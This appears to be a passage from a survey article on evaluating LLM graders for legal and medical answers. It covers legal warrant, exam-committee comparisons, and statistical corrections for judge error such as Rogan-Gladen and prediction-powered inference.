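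In a September 2026 position paper, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a fuller test. They define legal warrant as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k, which includes the jurisdiction, court, date, stage of the case and kind of user. An authority warrants a claim only if it exists, applies in that context, is current, has the status the system gives it and supports the claim itself.

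A source's legal status matters because a statute, a Supreme Court ruling, a dissent and a government web page do not bind a judge equally, even if they contain the same sentence. In one of Magesh and colleagues' examples, Westlaw presented a ruling by three judges of a federal appeals court as the court's own, although a larger panel of the same court had since overruled it.

Whether an answer is correct can depend on when it is graded. One answer the researchers got from Ask Practical Law AI was that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. That was wrong in spring 2024, because the Fifth Circuit had struck down such a ban the year before. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision, so the same answer would now be correct. The article that the tool cited would still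 not support the answer, because the article reported the Fifth Circuit's ruling.

Faithfulness judges are usually instructed not to consider outside legal knowledge. The grading prompt in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) limits the judge to the supplied legal context and rules out assumptions about what the law should be. Under the same prompt, a shared topic does not count as support, and an unsupported main conclusion is worse than an unsupported side claim. Limiting the judge to the supplied context keeps faithfulness separate from correctness, as a good faithfulness test should, but it also means that a perfect score cannot show that the law still applies.

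### A faithful answer with the wrong deadline

Taranukhin and Shwartz's main example shows how an answer can pass a faithfulness check but lack warrant. Suppose a woman loses a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs in a judgment entered on 1 May 2026. She asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. The system retrieves Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, and answers, "Yes. You must file a notice of appeal within 30 days of the judgment."

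The next part of the rule, 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Her last day to file is 30 June. Under the 30-day rule it would be 1 June, because the thirtieth day is a Sunday.

| Question about the cited rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Yes |
| Is it about appeal deadlines? | Yes |
| Is it in force? | Yes |
| Does the retrieved text give 30 days? | Yes |
| Does it apply to a case against a federal agency? | No |
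| Does it support her deadline? | No |

Ragas might extract one statement from this answer, find 30 days in the retrieved text and return a faithfulness score of 1.0. Its checking step receives the statements and the text but not the question, so its input may not show that the opponent was a federal agency. The same answer and passage would have been right if she had sued a private company, and a judge given only those two texts could not distinguish the two cases.

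Giving the judge the question would help but might not be enough. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) mentions exceptions, so a careful judge could refuse to pass the answer until it had read them. But to work out the correct deadline, it would need Rule 4(a)(1)(B), which the retriever did not supply.

The error is serious even though the false deadline is earlier than the real one. If the woman asked on 10 June, she might give up an appeal she could still file. The opposite mistake, telling someone with a private dispute that they have 60 days, could make them miss the deadline.

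### The pilot

To test whether people could apply their labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six legal questions, including this one, and three short answers to each. One answer applies the usual rule without checking whether it fits, one refuses to help or gives a generic disclaimer, and one states only what the law supports. The 18 answers yielded 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. The labels for whole answers were as follows:

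| Type of answer | Source exists and is on topic | Sentence fully supported | Warranted | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refusal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Limited to what the law supports | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Checking that the source existed and was on topic did not separate good answers from bad ones at all. Warrant alone is also not enough to judge refusals, because when the system refused, it made no unsupported legal claims but withheld help it could safely have given. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore grade the response separately, according to whether the system should have answered, narrowed the claim, asked for a missing fact, warned the user, corrected a false premise or declined.

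The pilot is weaker evidence that assessing warrant adds anything to a strict test of support. All five answers that failed on warrant had also fallen short of full sentence support (three were labelled "partial" and two "fail"), so a grader who accepted only full support would have rejected the same five.

However, that grader would need to know the law. One of the five answers stated that abortion restrictions are unconstitutional if they impose an "undue burden", citing *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. A grader who had read only *Casey* could easily call this fully supported. To give it a lower label, the grader would have to know that the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022.

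Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote both the questions and the answers, and tested no real system. They acknowledge that the pilot shows only that the labels are workable, not how common the failures are. Their next step would be to test several public systems on 20 to 50 questions, with two annotators per item. They accept that their case would be weaker if warrant labels rarely changed a system's evaluation.

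They also propose weighting errors by the harm they could do:

weighted error = Σ w(c) · 1[c is unsupported, overbroad or out of scope] / Σ w(c),

where w(c) is the weight of claim c and the bracket equals 1 for a faulty claim and 0 for any other. Suppose an answer makes four correct background claims with a weight of 1 each and gives one wrong filing deadline with a weight of 5. The plain error rate is 1/5, or 20%, while the weighted rate is 5/9, or 56%. This addresses a fault in Ragas and VeriFact, which give every claim the same weight. But the result depends heavily on the weights, so the paper recommends setting them before the test and reporting how much the results change with other choices.

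Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that the labels for 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. They would let an LLM propose labels but have a legal expert confirm those for high-risk claims.

### Where graders diverged from an exam committee

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM graders with an official panel of legal examiners. Poland uses the exam to select members of its National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. Each part is worth 100 points.

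GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik achieved satisfactory scores on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part of the exam. The LLM judge's assessments often differed from the examining committee's. Karp and colleagues conclude that current models cannot replace independent examiners, and argue that the aim in law is to be "always correct" and not merely "correct on average".

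The comparison covers only three models and one exam, so it includes few written judgments, and a second committee might have given different marks. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence on LLM judges in general. The result still matters because the committee was doing its normal job under official rules, which makes the comparison more independent than one where researchers grade answers to their own questions.

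The models had also looked better during development than in the exam itself. Karp and colleagues developed their system on five past exams, which had 250 multiple-choice questions but only five written cases. The preliminary results were satisfactory.

Part of the written task has fixed answers and can be graded by comparing values. Before considering the merits of an appeal, the Chamber checks whether the appellant filed on time and paid the right fee. For supplies and services, the fee is 7,500 or 15,000 zloty, depending on where the authority published the contract notice. The researchers had an LLM extract the dates and other facts, then calculated the deadline by rule. The rest of the judgment has to explain why each allegation succeeds or fails, and two good judgments may do so in different ways.

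### Statutes, official answers and smaller units

Agreement was higher on questions about Korean fire-safety law. For *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions that the public had sent to the National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official answers. Their LLM judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers they checked, and most of its errors came from grading too strictly.

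Strict errors are safer because they reject a good answer instead of accepting a bad one. If most of the disagreements, which made up 11.7% of answers, were strict, the judge accepted fewer than 6 bad answers in every 100 it graded. But if 20 in every 100 were bad, for example, it might still have missed more than a quarter of them.

The human raters were two of the paper's authors, who work in data science. They compared each answer with the official one, and the LLM judge had much the same task. The 88.3% therefore shows how well an LLM can match an answer against a reference, not how well it can work out what the law requires.

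Judging answers would be much harder without the official answer. For example, one person asked whether an outdoor corridor counts towards a floor's area when deciding if the floor is legally "windowless", a status that can require extra equipment such as sprinklers. The fire-safety decree defines a windowless floor but refers to a building decree for how to measure its area, so a judge given only the fire-safety decree could not check the answer.

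The retrievers often missed relevant provisions. The best one put only 54.7% of them in its top ten results, even after the researchers used citations between statutes to improve the ranking. A faithfulness judge that read those ten results would often be missing part of the relevant law.

Chae and colleagues also tested what models do when a linked provision is missing. They had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions that require two provisions, and kept 3,395 after filtering out faulty ones. They then withheld one provision, so that the correct choice was "Cannot be answered". Models with extra training on the subject were more likely to choose a specific answer anyway. A grader with the same tendency could supply the missing provision from memory and pass an unsupported claim, even though a bank or law firm might expect specialist training to make it safer.

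A grader may also rely on outdated law from its training data. Korea reorganised its fire-safety code in 2022, and according to the paper, models trained on earlier text often give obsolete standards. A grader that relied on those standards could reject an answer that correctly followed the new code.

Grading an answer in smaller units may help a grader match lawyers' judgments. Enguehard and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ*, split an answer into "legal data points", each a self-contained piece of information, and have an LLM grade the points without a reference answer. Their method came closer to experts' ratings than the alternatives they tested, and it helped the experts agree with one another. This makes sense for long answers, where two lawyers may give different overall marks because they noticed different mistakes. Splitting would not have helped with the answer about the appeal deadline,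 because that answer contains only one point, and the retrieved rule appears to support it.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge: Rapid Evaluation of Legal Document Recommendation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) studied LLM judges for a system that recommends legal documents. They found that Krippendorff's alpha can be misleading when most ratings fall into one category, and preferred rank correlations and Gwet's AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales. Their criticism of alpha is sound, but AC2, like AC1, stays high when a judge misses the rare bad items. It is therefore more suitable for choosing a judge of document relevance than for showing that a judge can find the few misgrounded citations in a brief.

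### Why some graders did better

Both judges used a reference answer, so the difference between the Korean and Polish results more likely comes from the form of the answers. The fire agency's answers are short and usually settle one point, so a grader can look for that point. A written judgment has many parts, and a candidate can reach the right outcome for the wrong legal reason or depart from the reference and still argue well. Marking such a script takes the kind of legal judgement that the exam is meant to test.

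The human grading also differed. The Korean raters followed nearly the same procedure as the judge, while the Polish committee marked the scripts as it would any candidate's. The 88.3% figure may be lower when practising lawyers grade without the official answer.

The graders in *Fact or Fiction?* also had the advantage of receiving the cited sources. An LLM can compare a claim with a passage quickly, and the better models seem to do it well. But checking whether the passage is still good law and whether it governs the case at hand requires other documents. A legal grader could also receive the date, the jurisdiction, the user's question and access to a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each case. None of these studies shows how closely such a grader would agree with lawyers, so a firm would have to test it on its own cases.

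### What courts and bar associations require

American lawyers are responsible for what they file, whoever or whatever drafted it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. In 2023, a federal court in New York used this rule to sanction the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* who had submitted cases invented by ChatGPT.

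The problem has since grown. *Legal Hallucination*, from a Princeton research group, identifies more than 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations and reports that judges increasingly impose sanctions because lighter penalties have not worked.

By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. The Tenth Circuit's proposed rule goes further and would require a person to check AI-drafted filings. An automated check alone would not meet that requirement, however closely it agreed with lawyers.

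Professional rules support the same conclusion. Most states have adopted a version of the American Bar Association's model rules, which require competence (Rule 1.1) and reasonable supervision of work by non-lawyers (Rule 5.3). Bar associations in California, New York and Florida have published guidance on applying these duties to AI, and California and New York expect lawyers to understand the risks of the tools they use. Magesh and colleagues point out that lawyers could hardly understand these risks when no legal AI company had published its products' error rates. Similarly, a firm that relies on a vendor's automatic checker needs to know its sensitivity to misgrounded citations as well as invented ones.

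Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, how much a lawyer must check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may need to check less when experience gives good reason to trust the tool. This could justify a light check on a list of ideas for further research. A light check is much harder to justify for a court filing, where one bad citation can bring a sanction.

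Suppose a brief has 30 citations, 3 of them misgrounded, and a checker catches each misgrounded one with probability 0.9. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A lawyer could use the checker's warnings to decide which citations to examine first, but would still have to read all 30 cited passages and look up how later courts had treated them.

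## Correcting a faithfulness rate for the judge's mistakes

A hospital or law firm may want to know what share of its system's claims are unfaithful. The share that an LLM judge flags is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out unfaithful claims that the judge misses. If people label a small sample of the same claims, they can estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake and correct the share accordingly. But when unfaithful claims are rare, the judge may add little to what the human labels show.

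### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review the standard solution, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true share of unfaithful claims, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the faithful ones, so the flagged rate is

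p = Se · θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (Se + Sp − 1)θ + (1 − Sp), and therefore

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 claims as unfaithful and has sensitivity of 0.81 and specificity of 0.87, as FaithJudge did on the clear cases in FaithBench. The corrected estimate of the share of unfaithful claims is (0.20 + 0.87 − 1) / (0.81 + 0.87 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.68, or about 10%. By this estimate, about 83 of the 200 flags are correct and 117 are false alarms, and the judge misses about 20 unfaithful claims.

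Raw rates also understate improvements. If a developer cut the true rate from 10% to 5%, this judge's flagged rate would fall only from 19.8% to 16.4%. A hospital that accepts at most 5% unfaithful claims should therefore compare the flagged rate with 16.4%, not 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts acceptance thresholds in this way as part of a statistical test.

### The error bars

People have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to LLM judges and include this uncertainty in the variance:

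Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here n is the number of claims the judge checked, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of unfaithful and faithful claims that people labelled. If people labelled 200 random claims in the example above, about 20 would be unfaithful and 180 faithful. The 95% interval around the 10% estimate would run from about 2% to 18%. About two-thirds of the variance comes from estimating the judge's specificity, so running the judge on more claims would hardly narrow the interval.

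In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels, split equally between correct and incorrect responses, produce an interval less than 0.1 wide. But the corrected score in that example is 0, so the interval can extend in only one direction. If the judge had accepted 70% of responses instead of 30%, the same formula would require about 540 labels.

Edwards and colleagues' medical example shows how a small validation sample can make a corrected rate imprecise. In a survey of 225 pregnant participants in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were consistent with anything from zero to nearly 10%.

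The formula can return a negative rate. If the judge in the first example had flagged only 10% of claims, the estimate would be −4%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but it can also mean that the sensitivity and specificity were measured on material unlike the claims being checked.

### When 2% of claims are unfaithful

If 20 of 1,000 claims are unfaithful, the same judge produces these results:

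| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Faithful | 127 | 853 | 980 |

Only 16 of the 143 flags are right, or about one in nine. A small error in the specificity also changes the corrected rate a lot. With the same number of flags, the rate would be 0.5% if the true specificity were 0.86 instead of 0.87, and 3.4% if it were 0.88.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a report on 21 LLM evaluators in use at the education company MagicSchool, describes false alarms as the main problem once real failures become rare. Even a 1% false-alarm rate overwhelmed the analysts. If one output in 1,000 fails, a judge with that rate and a sensitivity of 0.81 will flag about 13 outputs for every real failure it catches.

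For critical cases, MagicSchool uses several judges and accepts an output if any one of them passes it. This reduces false alarms, but it lets an error through if even one judge misses it. The company therefore tests its evaluators on severe cases that should always fail. A hospital would need the same safeguard before adopting such a rule.

### How many severe errors people must label

To show that a judge rarely misses severe errors, people need to label many severe errors, not just many ordinary claims. If the judge catches all n labeled severe errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%.

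| Severe errors tested, all caught | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss among 100 cases raises the limit to 4.7%. The limits are valid only if the cases are independent, so 100 copies of one dosing mistake provide much less evidence than 100 different mistakes.

If severe errors occur in two of every 1,000 claims, people would have to read about 150,000 claims to find 300. At the pace of the clinicians in the VeriFact study, this would take about 6,000 hours. A hospital can get more cases by changing doses or dates in accurate answers, but it should report those results separately because a planted error may be easier to catch than a natural one.

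### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach that does not require sensitivity and specificity. They start with the judge's average over a large unlabelled set and subtract its average error on a small labelled set:

θ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ].

The judge's verdict f is 1 if it flags a claim and 0 otherwise, and Y is the human label. There are N unlabelled claims and n labelled ones. For example, if the judge flags 21% of the labelled claims but people find 11% of them unfaithful, the judge's rate is 10 percentage points too high on that sample. If it also flags 20% of 10,000 unlabelled claims, the estimated share of unfaithful claims is 20% − (21% − 11%) = 10%.

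The 95% interval is

θ ± 1.96 √(σ²_error/n + σ²_judge/N),

where σ²_error is the variance of the judge's errors and σ²_judge is the variance of its verdicts. A poor judge can make this interval wider than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight, which falls towards zero when its verdicts carry little information.

The table gives the 95% margin of error for 200 randomly chosen human labels and a very large number of verdicts from the judge in the earlier examples. The figures for 2% are rough because the sample would contain only about four unfaithful claims.

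| Method | 10% unfaithful | 2% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points | ±1.9 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±7.0 points | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.9 points | ±4.7 points |
| Weighted version | ±3.6 points | ±1.9 points |

Only the weighted version improves on using the human labels alone. Adding the judge's verdicts helps as much as about 70 more human labels when the unfaithfulness rate is 10%, but only as much as about 16 when it is 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found the weighted version more precise than correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

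Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction beats human labels alone. By their formula, if 10% of claims are unfaithful, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.93 on both, and if 2% are unfaithful, it needs at least 0.98. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough at any win rate. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another comparison of model answers.

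The older correction, based on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, works better than prediction-powered inference when the share of unfaithful claims changes but the judge's behaviour does not. Suppose 30% of the labelled claims were unfaithful, but only 10% of the new ones are. The older correction still gives 10% on average, while prediction-powered inference gives about 16%, because it is accurate only if the judge's average error is the same in both sets.

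### ARES

In *ARES*, Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) applied prediction-powered inference to RAG. A language model first writes questions and answers from the system's documents, including some answers that contradict the source. These examples train three small judge models, one each for the retrieved passage's relevance, the answer's faithfulness and the answer's relevance. People then label a sample of real outputs to correct the judges' averages. The researchers found that ARES needed at least 150 labels, and they used 300 in their main tests.

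Those tests used mock RAG systems, which the researchers built by mixing good and bad examples in known proportions. ARES ranked these systems more accurately than Ragas did, with Kendall correlations 0.065 higher for passage relevance and 0.132 higher for answer relevance. The researchers tested faithfulness on two sets of human-labelled answers instead, using 200 labels in each for the correction.

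| | Conversations about Wikipedia | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful answers, human labels | 45.8% | 85.9% |
| Faithful answers, ARES estimate | 47.8% | 83.5% |
| Judge's accuracy on single answers | 62.5% | 84.0% |

Both estimates were wrong by at most 2.5 percentage points, even though the judge misjudged more than a third of the answers about Wikipedia. However, an estimate from the 200 human labels alone would typically be wrong by 2 to 3 points, so the result does not show that the judge helped. On the news articles, calling every answer faithful would have been right more often than the judge was (85.9%). If the judge was equally accurate on the labelled sample, then on both sets the interval formula gives a wider interval for ARES than for the human labels alone.

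ARES also used the labelled sample to decide when to stop training its judges, so their errors on it may be slightly smaller than on new answers. Prediction-powered inference, however, assumes that the judges are independent of that sample. Using separate labels for training and correction would avoid this problem.

### Error rates from another domain or model

Labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing them can reverse a comparison between two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions in maths and biology, and Mistral Large judged their answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

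| | True difference | Raw verdicts | Corrected with shared error rates | Weighted prediction-powered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, the correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and its 95% interval (−49 to −19) excluded the true value. The judge assessed Qwen's answers far more accurately than Gemma's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any mismatch. The weighted estimate, which used separate labels for each model, had the correct sign but was still 10 points too high.

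The maths result is more worrying because a test for equal error rates would have missed the problem. The judge's error rates for the two models did not differ significantly, yet the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Two systems with similar scores therefore need separate labelled samples, even if the judge seems equally good on both.

Changing the domain can cause similar failures. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted adjustments to judges' scores in one domain and applied them in another, in 1,176 combinations of 13 judges and eight domains. The gap in a judge's accuracy between the two domains only weakly predicted whether the adjustment would fail (correlation 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero). ARES also ranked systems poorly when its judges were switched from English to other languages (Kendall correlation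 0.33) or from text to computer code (0.28).

For the same reason, a hospital should not put FaithJudge's 0.81 and 0.87 into the formula for its own records.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether an LLM can replace human raters. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and counts how often the LLM matches the remaining raters at least as well as that person does. It also counts how often the person matches them at least as well as the LLM does, then lowers the person's score by a set allowance because human labels cost more. The LLM passes if it scores significantly higher than this reduced score for at least half of the raters. On nine of ten datasets, at least one combination of LLM and prompt passed.

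The recommended allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts, so the test is most lenient when the raters are clinicians or lawyers. A judge that always answers "supported" could pass it. If three clinicians agree exactly on 100 claims, 5 of them unsupported, this judge scores 0.95 and each clinician scores 1.00. Subtracting the allowance lowers each clinician's score to 0.80, so the judge wins despite missing every error. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test for imbalanced labels, which would suit faithfulness better.

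*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer test that allows different people to label different items, as in VeriFact's dataset. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the LLM passes if the test can rule out a fall in alpha of more than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 0.04 if the human alpha is 0.60. The judge in the earlier example that always answers "supported" would fail, because it would reduce alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

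Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best prompt from results on the same items. On an image dataset with known correct labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

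About 100 items were often sufficient. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2, because an LLM that answers at random can pass when human agreement is very low. A pass on 100 claims is also weak evidence about severe errors if the sample contains only two of them.

### When the human labels are disputed

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If raters caught every unfaithful claim but also wrongly rejected 3% of the faithful ones, a true unfaithfulness rate of 2% would be measured as about 5%. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. This is a concern in medicine, since the clinicians in the VeriFact study often disagreed about which claims a record did not support.

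Combining several ratings into one label can hide such disagreements. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that the usual approach can select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods. He et al. found that when raters disagree, combined labels often make LLM judges appear to match or surpass people, so they compared judges with people separately at each level of agreement. A hospital could similarly report the share of claims that at least one clinician rejected, the share that most rejected and the share that all rejected.

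### Reporting the rate and using the flags

Fiedler recommends stating whether a result is raw or corrected, where the labels came from, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also recommends reporting false-accept and false-reject rates for each line of a grading checklist. A hospital might write: "The judge flagged 20% of 1,000 claims. After correcting for its errors using 200 random claims that clinicians labelled, we estimate that 10% were unfaithful (95% interval 2% to 18%)."

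Correcting the rate does not make the individual flags more accurate. In that example, a flagged claim has about a 42% chance of being unfaithful and a passed claim about a 2% chance, before and after the correction. Someone would still have to check the 800 passed claims to find the 20 or so unfaithful ones that the judge missed.
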